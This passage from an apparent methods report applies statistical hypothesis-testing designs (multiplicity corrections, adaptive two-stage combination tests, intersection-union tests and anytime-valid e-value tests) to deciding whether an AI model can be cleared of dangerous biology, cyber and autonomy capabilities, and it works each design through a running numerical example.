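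Farmanfarmaian also simulated the original and corrected rules 200,000 times with no real effects anywhere. The original rule produced at least one false finding in 2.7% of runs, or 0.8% on a stricter reading of what it allowed after the first benchmark, and the corrected rule did so in 2.3%. Even the original rule therefore stayed within 5% in that scenario. The simulation does not cover cases where some effects are real and others are absent, but the bound from adding 0.025 and 0.025 does.

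The equal split was a natural choice, but Farmanfarmaian already had the results when making it. One finding depends on that choice, because the comparison where all candidates were wrong would have failed with 0.03 for the first benchmark and 0.02 for the pooled data. A developer relying on a split needs to record it before the first stage.

Splitting also wastes the evidence from the first stage. To clear a single capability at 0.025 using only new tasks, the evaluator needs 72 clean ones, however close the model came to passing the first stage.

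### Merging the p-values

A combination test keeps the first-stage evidence. The evaluator computes a stage-wise p-value from each stage's own tasks, p1 and p2, and merges them by a rule fixed before the first stage. In 1994 Bauer and Köhne built such a test from a method of R. A. Fisher's, which multiplies the p-values and compares the product with a limit, c. If the two p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

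P(p1 × p2 ≤ c) = c(1 − ln c).

Setting this to 0.05 gives c = 0.0087.

The evaluator can also stop after the first stage. Let them clear the capability at once if p1 is at most α1, and stop without clearing it if p1 exceeds α0. In between, they clear it if p2 is at most c/p1, which happens with probability c/p1 for a model at the threshold. Integrating c/p1 from α1 to α0 gives the second-stage part of the error, so the limits must satisfy

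α1 + c · ln(α0/α1) ≤ alpha.

With α1 = 0.0233, α0 = 0.5 and c = 0.0087, the left side is 0.0500. Giving up when p1 exceeds 0.5 allows the limit to be as high as 0.0233. If the evaluator continued to the second stage even when p1 exceeded 0.5, and cleared the model if the product was small enough, the chance of wrongly clearing it would rise to 5.6%.

If cyber were the only capability, its first-stage p-value of 0.192 would require p2 to be at most 0.0087/0.192 = 0.045, which takes 61 clean tasks. Biology alone, with a p-value of 0.046, would need only 33.

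P-values from task counts can take only certain values and are not evenly spread. Brannath and Fischer (2026) note in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that the guarantee still holds when p-values are conservative, as these are, but the test can then be much stricter than intended. With 60 first-stage tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.046, which is too large to clear a model immediately. Immediate clearance would take 74 tasks with no successes. If the evaluator always runs the fewest second-stage tasks that could clear the model, a model at the threshold on one capability passes only 1.9% of the time. Under the same rule, a model with a 1% success rate passes 62% of the time, compared with 48% under the equal split.

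The inverse-normal rule is another way to merge the evidence. The evaluator converts each p-value into a score, z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and clears the capability if

w1·z1 + w2·z2 ≥ 1.645, where w1² + w2² = 1.

If a model is at the threshold and its p-values are independent and evenly spread, the weighted sum has a standard normal distribution, so it reaches 1.645 in 5% of cases whatever the size of the second stage. The weights usually reflect the planned sizes of the two stages. They must stay fixed even if the second stage changes size, as Mehta, Mukhopadhyay and Posch (2025) stress in *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multi Arm, Multiple Endpoint, Two Stage Design*.

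With equal weights, cyber alone would need 52 clean tasks and biology alone 27, fewer than with Fisher's product. However, this version never clears anything on the first-stage results alone. The evaluator has to choose one rule beforehand, because calculating both and using the more favourable one would give a dangerous model another chance to be wrongly cleared.

### The conditional error function

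Proschan and Hunsberger took a more general approach in 1995. Before the first stage, the evaluator writes down a function, A, that gives the maximum allowed probability of false clearance in stage two for each possible first-stage result. A must lie between 0 and 1, and its average over first-stage results must be at most alpha if the model is dangerous. After seeing the first-stage result, the evaluator can choose any second-stage test that would clear a dangerous model with probability at most A.

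These conditions are enough to limit the overall error. For any dangerous model,

P(false clearance) = E[P(false clearance | first-stage result)] ≤ E[A] ≤ alpha.

The equality holds because the overall probability is the average of the conditional ones. The evaluator's choice of second-stage test guarantees the next inequality, and the choice of A guarantees the last. The number of second-stage tasks does not appear in the argument. The evaluator also needs a second-stage plan only for the first-stage result that occurred.

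Fisher's product test is a special case in which A is 1 when p1 is at most 0.0233, 0.0087/p1 when p1 is between 0.0233 and 0.5, and 0 when p1 is above 0.5. For the inverse-normal rule, A is 1 − Φ((1.645 − w1·z1)/w2). Brannath and Fischer show that any such function can also be written in terms of e-values.

Müller and Schäfer extended the idea to let researchers change an ordinary planned test partway through. The evaluator calculates the probability that the original test would now clear a model at the threshold, and uses it as A. Suppose a model succeeds once in the first 60 tasks of the 93-task cyber test, which allows one success. It must then fail all 33 remaining tasks to be cleared, and a model at the threshold has an 18.4% chance of doing so. The evaluator may replace those 33 tasks with any test that would clear a model at the threshold with no higher probability, such as 62 new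 tasks with one success allowed. An evaluator who changes nothing finishes the original test and loses no power. The method works only if the original test was planned before any data were collected.

The methods differ in detail, but they divide the decisions in much the same way:

| Fixed before stage one | Open until stage two begins |
|---|---|
| The danger threshold and the error allowance | The number of second-stage tasks for each capability |
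| The first-stage tasks and how to calculate their p-values | Which capabilities to test again |
| The combination rule with its limits and weights, or the conditional error function | The kind of second-stage test, if its p-value addresses the same threshold |
| The list of capabilities, and any allowance reserved for additions | The order or weights of the capabilities in stage two |

Jobjörnsson, Schaak and colleagues (2021), who bring these methods to economics in *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs*, point out that researchers may use the interim results in any way they like to decide on a change, along with information from outside the experiment. Friede and colleagues still recommend specifying the selection rule in advance, because otherwise researchers cannot calculate the design's power.

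The second-stage p-value must remain valid given the first-stage result. It must also test the same hypothesis, which is hard to arrange for developers who follow automated tests with expert ones. A Deep Dive that produces only a written judgment has no p-value to merge. And if experts get the model to succeed where automated prompts failed, the first-stage p-value made the model look safer than it is, and merging the two p-values carries that error into the verdict.

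### Several capabilities, dropped and added

To combine these methods with closed testing, the evaluator computes a first-stage and a second-stage p-value for every group of capabilities and merges the two. Each merged test has an error rate of at most alpha, so the closure argument still gives strong control.

Mehta and colleagues work through a schizophrenia trial with two doses and two outcomes, using invented p-values and an error allowance of 0.025. At the halfway point, the high dose's p-value for the main outcome is 0.00045. Every group of hypotheses that includes this effect has a p-value below the limit for early success, 0.00153, so the researchers can claim the effect immediately. For the high dose's second outcome, the p-values from the two stages, 0.0225 and 0.0112, combine to give 0.0012, and the relevant groups also fall below the final limit of 0.0245. The low dose fails on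 the main outcome because its p-values of 0.0952 and 0.1121 combine to give 0.0371, which is above that limit.

The trial continues to collect data on the high dose, but no statistical rule requires the researchers to test the main outcome for that dose again. An AI developer would need to be more cautious. If a model cleared for biology in stage one then succeeded at biology tasks in stage two, the 5% guarantee would be a poor reason to ignore those successes.

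The evaluator may also drop a capability after stage one, perhaps because the developer has decided to apply the safeguards anyway. The evaluator can't then clear that capability, but it still belongs to its groups. Each group's second-stage p-value is calculated from the members that weren't dropped, or set to 1 if all of them were.

Suppose the developer in the running example drops cyber and uses Fisher's product test. Clearing the other two capabilities would take 68 clean biology tasks and 47 clean autonomy tasks, 115 in all. If cyber had never been on the list, 93 clean tasks would have been enough.

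Adding a capability is harder, because the original error allowance did not include it. Zehetmayer, Bofill Roig and colleagues (2026) describe a solution in *An Adaptive Phase II Trial Design for Dose Selection and Addition*. Their trial of a drug against parasitic worms starts with two lower doses, because researchers do not yet know whether the highest is safe. They reserve a share of the allowance for the high dose. If they add that dose in stage two, the reserved share is its conditional error, because the dose has no first-stage data. Otherwise, the share goes to the other doses. A developer could similarly reserve a share for a capability that it expects to test only if early results look worrying. The evaluator would need a new allowance for a capability that nobody anticipated, which would raise the total risk of false clearance.

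Researchers often use these designs to concentrate on the most promising treatments. Jobjörnsson and colleagues simulated experiments with 100 participants and two treatments. Taking only the better treatment into the second stage gave a higher chance of finding at least one effect than a single-stage experiment of the same size. The chance was lower than in the single-stage experiment when both treatments went forward, because the interim look reduced statistical power and no treatment was dropped to offset the loss. In data from a farming game, their two-stage design detected an effect with 80 participants, while a single-stage design found none with 90.

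A developer that needs every capability cleared benefits from moving tasks to the capabilities that need them most, but it cannot gain statistical power by dropping a capability.

### The running example with a second stage

The evaluator chose Fisher's product test in advance, with limits of 0.0233, 0.5 and 0.0087, and Bonferroni p-values for groups. The Bonferroni p-value for a group of m capabilities is m times the smallest individual p-value. The table gives the first-stage p-values and the largest second-stage p-value at which the evaluator could still reject each hypothesis. The last column assumes the model then fails 60 biology tasks, 76 cyber tasks and 33 autonomy tasks.

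| The model is dangerous in | First-stage p-value | Second-stage limit | Second-stage p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, cyber and autonomy | 0.138 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Biology and cyber | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Biology and autonomy | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.092 |
| Cyber and autonomy | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Biology | 0.046 | 0.189 | 0.046 |
| Cyber | 0.192 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Autonomy | 0.046 | 0.189 | 0.184 |

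None of the first-stage p-values is low enough for immediate rejection or high enough to stop the evaluation. All seven second-stage p-values meet their limits, so 169 clean tasks clear the model on all three capabilities. Cyber needs 76 of these tasks because its result has to reject the hypothesis about all three capabilities. Biology needs 60 to reject the hypothesis about biology and autonomy together. Autonomy needs 33 because it then has to pass only the test of autonomy alone.

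One success in the second stage can undo much of this, depending on where it occurs:

- On an autonomy task, it costs only the autonomy clearance.
- On a biology task, it costs both biology and autonomy, because the evaluator can no longer reject the hypothesis that pairs them.
- On a cyber task, it prevents every clearance, because neither of the other results is strong enough to reject the hypothesis about all three.

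The evaluator can't fix the problem by adding a third set of tasks, because this design has already used the full permitted chance of wrongly clearing the model. To allow more stages, the evaluator must arrange for them before seeing the second-stage results. Brannath and Fischer call one way of doing this a recursive combination test. The evaluator uses the conditional error left after stage one as the error limit for a new two-stage test, and can repeat this for as many stages as needed.

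The next table shows how the choice of method changes the number of clean second-stage tasks needed to clear all three capabilities and which capabilities are still cleared if the model succeeds on one of the cyber tasks.

| Method | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Total | Cleared despite one cyber success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal alpha split, Holm on new data | 94 | 72 | 86 | 252 | Biology, autonomy |
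| Fisher's product, equal weights in stage two | 60 | 76 | 33 | 169 | None |
| Fisher's product, fixed order in stage two | 54 | 61 | 47 | 162 | Biology, autonomy |
| Inverse-normal, equal weights | 50 | 65 | 27 | 142 | None |
| Conditional error of a planned 120-task test | 33 | 60 | 33 | 126 | Biology, autonomy |

In the fixed-order version, the evaluator uses the first-stage results to rank biology first, then autonomy, then cyber, and judges each group in stage two by its highest-ranked member. This is valid because the evaluator chooses the order before seeing any second-stage data. The fixed order takes seven fewer tasks than equal weights, and a bad cyber result can't affect the conclusions about biology and autonomy.

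The last row starts from a plan to run 120 tasks per capability and clear any capability with at most one success. A model at the threshold passes such a test 1.55% of the time, which is within the Bonferroni limit of 1.67%. After the first 60 tasks, the plan would clear such a model with probability 19.2% on biology and the same on autonomy, so the evaluator can replace the remaining 60 tasks for each with 33 on which no successes are allowed. The model has already had its one permitted success on cyber, so that test still needs all 60. The drawback is that two cyber successes in stage one would have ruled out clearing the model on cyber, whereas Fisher's product test for cyber alone could still have cleared it.

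A plan that assumes no successes can be a poor choice, because even a model that rarely succeeds will probably succeed at least once. If the model's true success rate is 1% on every capability, it has an 18% chance of completing the 169 tasks without a success, and an 8% chance of completing the 252. With Fisher's product test, the evaluator could instead choose 95 biology, 114 cyber and 61 autonomy tasks, enough to tolerate one success in each. With those 270 tasks, the evaluator would clear the model on all three capabilities about 52% of the time. Leaving the 120-task plan unchanged would lower that to 42%, but with only 180 more tasks.

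The stopping limit also needs care when there are several capabilities. If the model had succeeded once in each of the three areas, each individual p-value would have been 0.192, well below the limit of 0.5. But the Bonferroni p-value for all three together would have been 0.575, so the evaluation would have ended with nothing cleared.

### What flexibility costs

Tsiatis and Mehta (2003) showed in *On the inefficiency of the adaptive design for monitoring clinical trials* that a standard group-sequential test can always improve on an adaptive design of this kind. In a group-sequential test, researchers schedule several looks at the accumulating data and set the limits for each in advance. At each look they use the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses explain all the data so far. Jennison and Turnbull found in simulations that adaptive tests performed considerably worse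 than group-sequential ones.

*Efficient adaptive designs with mid-course sample size adjustment in clinical trials* (2011) attributes the criticism to the use of adjusted test statistics that are not "sufficient", meaning that they depend on more than the summary of the data that contains all the relevant information. For independent tasks with a common success rate, that summary is the total number of successes and attempts. A combination test also depends on when the successes occurred, even though this should not matter.

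Suppose cyber is the only capability, and a model succeeds on two of 136 tasks, with 60 tasks in the first stage and 76 in the second. A test fixed in advance at 136 tasks gives a p-value of 0.031 and clears the model. Fisher's product test clears it only if both successes occur in the first stage, which gives a product of 0.0085. The product is 0.019 with one success in each stage and 0.012 with both in the second, which is too high to clear the model.

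The distortion can also favour the model. If a model fails all 60 first-stage biology tasks, Fisher's product test for biology alone would clear it even if it then succeeded on 43 of 1,000 further tasks, because the second-stage p-value of about 0.17 is below the limit of 0.189. The pooled record, 43 successes in 1,060 tasks, has a p-value of about 0.09. The error rate of the whole procedure is still at most 5%, but few safety teams would want to defend that clearance. They can avoid it by also requiring the model to pass the ordinary pooled test, since an extra requirement cannot increase the chance of a false clearance.

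The inverse-normal rule has a similar problem when the second stage grows. If the evaluator planned two stages of 60 tasks but ran 240 in the second, the fixed equal weights for the two stages would make each first-stage task count twice as much as each second-stage task.

Burman and Sonesson, in a survey cited by Bartroff and Lai, argued that criticism of adaptive designs as inefficient may be unconvincing where researchers value flexibility more than power, or cannot specify important quantities at the start. This describes many AI evaluations. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides case by case whether to order a Deep Dive, and nobody can calculate in advance how a committee will react to every possible result.

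Bartroff and Lai try to offer both flexibility and efficiency. Their designs use likelihood ratios on the pooled data and set the limits by calculating how the choice of size changes the chance of error. In simulations with normally distributed data, their three-stage test performed about as well as the best adaptive test Jennison and Turnbull could construct, without requiring researchers to specify an effect size in advance. But the calculation requires a formula for the second-stage size, so it can't accommodate an unforeseen decision.

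They also criticise the usual way of choosing that size. Researchers often use conditional power, the probability that the test will succeed given the results so far, and calculate it as though the first-stage estimate were exact. In the running example, the model's observed success rate in biology is zero, so it would seem certain to fail every second-stage biology task, however many there were. If its true success rate were 1%, it would have only a 55% chance of failing all of 60 more tasks. Bartroff and Lai enlarge the second stage to allow for this uncertainty and keep a third stage in reserve. In the methods described here, poor estimates do not push the chance of false clearance above its limit, but they can leave a harmless model uncleared after an expensive second stage.

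Much of the efficiency objection doesn't apply to Müller and Schäfer's approach, because the evaluator can begin with an efficient test and loses efficiency only if they change it. For cyber alone, finishing the planned 93-task test takes 33 more clean tasks, compared with 61 under Fisher's product. Mehta, who co-wrote the 2003 critique, now works on adaptive designs. In the 2025 simulations, he and his colleagues found the conditional error method had more power than combining p-values in every scenario they tried.

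The difference of 28 tasks hardly matters for an automated test, but it could be decisive if specialists must spend a day on each task. A developer that can describe its second stage in advance should therefore plan an ordinary pooled test for each capability and write down its full size. It can then use the conditional error of that test if it needs to change the second stage because of the first results or a committee's decision.

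## The case for no correction when every test must be passed

In the running example, Fisher's product test needed 169 clean second-stage tasks to clear the model on all three capabilities. Of these, 42 served only to reject hypotheses about groups of capabilities. A developer that will release the model only after clearing it for biology, cyber and autonomy can skip those 42 tasks. If the developer does nothing until it has all three clearances, wrongly clearing the model for biology does no harm by itself. The evaluator then has to limit only the chance of a false approval, which is a decision to release a model that is dangerous in at least one capability.

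### The intersection-union test

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer who must decide whether a product meets several standards. An American specification for upholstery fabric, for example, set nine requirements for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Berger proposed testing each requirement separately at the full alpha and accepting the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger could not find this very simple rule in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control.

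Statisticians now call it an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that the product fails at least one standard. For an AI model, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in at least one of biology, cyber and autonomy. To approve the model, the evaluator must reject H_i for every capability.

Suppose the model is dangerous in capability j, whatever it can do elsewhere. The evaluator cannot approve it without rejecting H_j, so

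P(false approval) ≤ P(the evaluator rejects H_j) ≤ alpha.

This holds no matter how the results on different capabilities depend on one another, because two events can't both happen more often than either one does. Berger valued this because some of the fabric measurements are counts, others are continuous, and several are probably correlated. A realistic joint model of all nine would be very hard to write down, but testing each one separately is easy.

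Berger also showed that the bound is tight in typical cases. The chance of false approval is greatest when the product narrowly fails one standard and easily meets the rest. With 60 tasks per capability, a model with a 5% success rate in biology and no ability in the other areas would be approved 4.6% of the time. A model with a 5% success rate in all three areas would be approved only about once in 10,000 attempts if the tests are independent, because it would have to pass all three by chance.

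Drug regulators apply the same rule to what the FDA calls co-primary endpoints, all of which a drug must improve. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Researchers usually design trials of combination vaccines to show success against every pathogen covered. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines regulator (EMEA), explains that such trials need no correction because researchers cannot pick the most favourable result. The trial described in *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children* succeeds only if the new approach is no less safe and also shortens intravenous treatment, and the researchers test both at the full significance level.

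### The price in power

The rule makes it harder to approve a harmless model. If each of three independent tests has 80% power, a harmless model's chance of passing all three is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten such tests it would be 11%. If the tests are dependent, the chance could be lower or higher. EMEA notes that in the worst case the chances of wrongly failing each test add up, which would leave the three tests with a combined power of 40%. If the tests always passed or failed together, the combined power would still be 80%.

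An evaluator who requires a model to pass every test can leave the significance level unadjusted, but needs more data to raise the power of each test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) makes this point about software changes that must not harm any of several measures. For a model with a true success rate of 1%, 124 tasks are enough for at least 80% power on one capability. To have an 81% chance of clearing the model on all three capabilities, the evaluator needs 153 tasks per capability, with three successes allowed in each.

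The FDA advises drug companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, because adding endpoints reduces statistical power. An AI developer has less freedom to shorten its list, since a capability it leaves out may be the dangerous one.

Some statisticians would recover power by relaxing the individual tests. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, point out that two independent tests at 2.5% wrongly approve a drug that is ineffective on both endpoints only 0.06% of the time. Testing each at 15.8% would raise that rate to 2.5%. They accept that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are related.

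But that calculation assumes that the drug works on neither endpoint. If it clearly works on one, regulators would wrongly approve it 15.8% of the time. The same adjustment for three capabilities would raise an alpha of 5% to 36.8%, so a model could pass a test with one success in 60 tasks. A model at the danger threshold in biology and harmless elsewhere would then be cleared 19% of the time. The FDA rejects any such increase in alpha because it wants firm evidence on every endpoint it considers critical.

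More sophisticated rules can gain power without exceeding alpha, but *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that their rejection regions are "non-monotone", which means that a better result can turn an approval into a refusal. Such a rule could approve a model that succeeded once in biology and once in cyber, but refuse one that succeeded only in cyber. Berger showed that, under certain conditions, the intersection-union test is the most powerful rule without this defect. A safety team would struggle to defend a rule that rewarded extra dangerous successes, so it probably has to accept the loss of power.

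### The second stage still needs its correction

Because a model must pass every test to be cleared, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for testing several capabilities. But the evaluator must still account for the second stage, which gives the model another chance to pass within each capability.

In the running example, the evaluator can apply Fisher's product test to each capability separately. To be cleared, a model must then fail all 33 second-stage tasks in biology, all 33 in autonomy and all 61 in cyber, for a total of 127. A model with a true success rate of 1% in every area has a 28% chance of failing all 127, compared with an 18% chance of failing all 169 tasks required with the correction. If the evaluator instead plans to tolerate one second-stage success per capability, such a model has a 58% chance of approval with 218 tasks, compared with 52% with the 270 tasks required with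 the correction.

Biology needs a second stage even though its first-stage p-value of 0.046 is below 0.05. The evaluator could have stopped there if the plan had been for a single stage. But if they cleared every capability with a first-stage p-value of up to 0.05 and gave the others a second stage under Fisher's limits, a model at the threshold on one capability could pass that capability 5.7% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other two tests as well would not lower that chance if it had no ability in those capabilities, because it would pass those tests every time.

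### Where the argument fails

The proof covers a single decision that depends on every clearance. If the developer cannot clear the model for cyber but releases it anyway, with safeguards against cyber misuse and none for biology or autonomy, it is acting on separate clearances. If it does this whenever the model passes on some capabilities and fails on others, the chance of wrongly omitting at least one safeguard returns to 14.3% for a model at the threshold on all three, even with a single stage of testing. OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-6.2 Sol were of this kind, because they differed by category. A developer that commits to cyber safeguards before testing can instead require the model to pass only the other two tests.

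Researchers disagree about whether separate decisions need a correction. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that a claim about one hypothesis has an error rate of alpha however many others a researcher tests, and that the familywise error rate matters only for a claim about the whole group. Niehaus and colleagues observe that the FDA is almost certain to make at least one false approval across all its decisions, but that it would approve almost nothing if it tried to control that probability.

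Rubin is right that testing cyber as well doesn't make the biology verdict less reliable. Which decisions to group is a policy choice, and there is a good reason to group these, because all the clearances for one model determine the protections on a single release. *Adjusting for Multiple Comparisons* (2020), from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, similarly limits the total error across all the confirmatory tests behind one policy decision. Applied literally, its rule would also require a correction when every test must succeed, but the proof shows that this correction is unnecessary.

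The argument also fails when an evaluator has several tests of the same capability and would clear the model for passing any one of them. The FDA requires a correction, for example, when a burn treatment could succeed either by closing wounds faster or by reducing scars. An evaluator with three biology tests must likewise divide alpha among them if one reassuring result is enough, but can use the full 5% for each test if all three must be reassuring.

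Repeated attempts at approval have the same effect. A developer might respond to a refusal by running the whole evaluation again on new tasks. A model at the threshold in one area and harmless elsewhere has up to a 5% chance of being approved on each attempt, so it could have a 23% chance of being approved within five attempts. The 5% bound applies to the release decision only if the developer counts all the attempts as parts of one procedure.

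### Where the two sides agree

Hochberg's procedure clears every capability when the largest p-value is at most alpha, which is exactly when an intersection-union test approves the model. In a single-stage evaluation, a developer who uses Hochberg's correction would therefore approve the same models as one who makes no correction. The results differ only when some capability fails its test, because the all-must-pass rule then clears nothing, while Hochberg's procedure may still clear another capability, such as biology, at a stricter limit.

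Hochberg's method justifies these partial clearances only if its assumption about dependence holds. The all-must-pass rule doesn't need that assumption. If the developer discards every clearance when the model fails any test, the rule also controls the familywise error rate, because a false clearance can then occur only as part of a false approval. EMEA therefore classes the rule as a closed test.

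Fixed-order testing also approves the same models, allows partial clearances, and makes no assumption about dependence. It could also have matched the 127 tasks. If the evaluator had set the order as biology, autonomy, cyber before stage one and used it in both stages, each capability would have needed only its own product test. A failure in cyber would have left the biology and autonomy clearances intact. A developer that can choose an order in advance therefore loses nothing by controlling false clearances as well as false approvals.

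### When the null hypothesis is "no added danger"

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends lenient corrections in uplift studies for a different reason. These studies usually start from the null hypothesis that the model makes no difference to what people can do. Rejecting that hypothesis means finding danger, so a strict correction makes danger harder to find.

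| Null hypothesis | Rejecting it means | Type I error | Effect of a stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds no danger | Raising an alarm | False alarm | More real dangers go unnoticed |
| The model is dangerous | Clearing it | False clearance | Fewer dangerous models get through |

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. All of them had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for both groups and found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only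 comparison.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction unnecessary. He argued that Bonferroni's method guards against searching through many unrelated hypotheses, whereas this study had one obvious question, and that the correction led OpenAI to understate the risk. Walsh (2024) describes the correction as the core objection among the study's critics. OpenAI had warned that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. Marcus's criticism is persuasive, although a total that critics choose after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one the researchers specified beforehand.

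Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry them, such as a fivefold improvement. If the researchers then divided alpha among fifty comparisons, the number that OpenAI's measures, tasks and groups produce, each one-sided test would miss that uplift about 42% of the time instead of 5%, assuming normally distributed results.

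This advice doesn't apply to a test that presumes danger, where a lenient correction would let dangerous models through more often. Similarly, EMEA considers corrections counterproductive when researchers run many tests to flag a drug's possible side effects, but it generally treats a safety claim that supports approval like a claim that the drug works.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for results that are not significant. This reverses the null hypothesis, as the tests in the running example do. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that researchers choose a bound in advance and try to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large. Environmental regulators already reverse the null hypothesis. Under the *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, field studies start from the assumption that a pesticide does harm,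 because simpler tests have not excluded the risk. Much the same reasoning applies to a model that automated tests have failed to clear.

The standard equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large positive effect and one to rule out a large negative effect. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) identifies this as an intersection-union test, so each part can use the full alpha. An evaluator worried only about uplift needs just the upper bound. If several measures of uplift must all fall below their bounds, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of measures.

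Suppose OpenAI's estimate of 0.88 points for experts had a standard error of 0.5, and that a gain of 1.5 points would be dangerous. The ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.039, which is significant alone but not after a Bonferroni correction for even two comparisons. The equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.11, so the researchers could not rule out a dangerous gain either. To rule one out with the same estimate, they would need about 75% more participants.

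## The case for testing that may stop at any time

An evaluator who falls just short of a firm conclusion usually wants more data. A two-stage design allows the evaluator to add data only once, unless further additions were arranged in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that people who test AI systems often check only 10 to 50 cases, choosing them as they go and stopping without a rule set beforehand. Two planned stages are too rigid for these evaluators, who need a test that stays valid whenever they stop.

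An ordinary p-value does not keep the false-positive rate at its stated level when researchers check the data repeatedly and can stop at any time. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of two groups with no real difference between them. Checking the data up to 100 times, and stopping as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, produced a false effect in 37.6% of studies. A test based on e-values, designed for repeated checks, produced one in 2.2%.

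### Evidence that builds up task by task

The simplest such test uses the likelihood ratio. Before testing, the evaluator picks a success rate that a harmless model might have, say 1%. After each task, they divide the probability of the outcome at that rate by its probability at the 5% danger threshold. The ratio is 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, for a failed task and 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, for a success. The evaluator starts with 1, multiplies by each task's ratio in turn, and clears the model if the product ever reaches 20, which is 1/alpha.

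The error stays within 5% for the following reasons:

1. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds on the next task with probability q, which is at least 0.05. The expected ratio is 0.2q + 1.042(1 − q). This is exactly 1 when q is 0.05, and less than 1 when q is higher.
2. The product's expected value after the next task is therefore never more than its current value, whatever has happened so far. Statisticians call a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property a test supermartingale. No stopping rule can push its expected final value above 1.
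3. Let the evaluator stop on reaching 20, or after n tasks if that never happens. The expected final value is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. Since it is at most 1, that probability is at most 1/20, however large n is.

This result is Ville's inequality. With M_t for the product after t tasks, and a dangerous model,

P(M_t ≥ 1/alpha for some t) ≤ alpha.

An e-value is any nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is dangerous. An e-process is a process that gives an e-value whenever the evaluator stops. Patra and Jha explain it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, the game is fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20.

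The argument requires only that a dangerous model's chance of success on the next task, given all the results so far, is at least 5%. The tasks need not be independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relies on this to certify systems of several AI agents, whose failures it found to be dependent. Random draws from a very large pool of tasks meet the condition, but draws from a small pool may not. For example, if a model can solve 10 tasks out of 200 and the first draw is one of them, only 9 of the remaining 199 are solvable, or 4.5%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, describe a version of the test that recalculates the threshold after each draw.

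In the running example, the product after the first 60 tasks is 11.9 for biology, 2.3 for cyber and 11.9 for autonomy. None has reached 20, but the evaluator can keep testing. Reaching 20 would need 13 more clean tasks each for biology and autonomy, and 53 for cyber.

### What the freedom to continue costs

The table compares this test with tests of a fixed size. The last two columns give the chance that, by that point, the evaluator has cleared a model with a true success rate of 1%.

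| Successes so far | Tasks needed, fixed size | Tasks needed, running product | Chance of clearance, fixed size | Chance of clearance, running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 | 55% | 48% |
| 1 | 93 | 113 | 76% | 72% |
| 2 | 124 | 153 | 87% | 84% |
| 3 | 153 | 193 | 93% | 90% |

With fixed-size tests, an evaluator who moves down the rows as successes occur would wrongly clear a model at the threshold 10.6% of the time by the fourth row. With the running product, the error is 4.5% by the fourth row and never exceeds 4.9%, however far down the evaluator goes.

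The running product needs 14 more clean tasks than the fixed test in the first row, and the difference is larger in the other rows. Patra and Jha note that an anytime-valid test cannot have more power at a size fixed in advance than the best test designed for that size. An evaluator who can run exactly 124 tasks has an 87% chance of clearing the 1% model with the fixed test and a 72% chance with the running product. But an evaluator who can run up to 193 tasks has a 90% chance with the running product, and would use 112 tasks on average. With no limit, they would be certain to clear this model eventually, after an average of about 122 tasks.

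The loss of power can be much larger. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, simulated a test of the mean of normally distributed data. The fixed-size test had a power of 0.90, while an e-process limited to 510 observations had a power of 0.44. They estimate that such tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the power of a fixed-size test.

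Their alternative starts from an ordinary planned test. At each look, the researcher calculates the probability that this test would eventually reject the null hypothesis if the null were true, and stops as soon as that probability is high enough. Müller and Schäfer use the same probability, called the conditional error, to change a test partway through. In the same simulation, the new method had a power of 0.91, and in typical cases it needed a maximum sample only about 2% larger than the fixed test's. That is a strong result for researchers who want to stop early, but it is less useful to an evaluator whose results are still unclear at the planned end, because the method as described doesn't provide for further testing.

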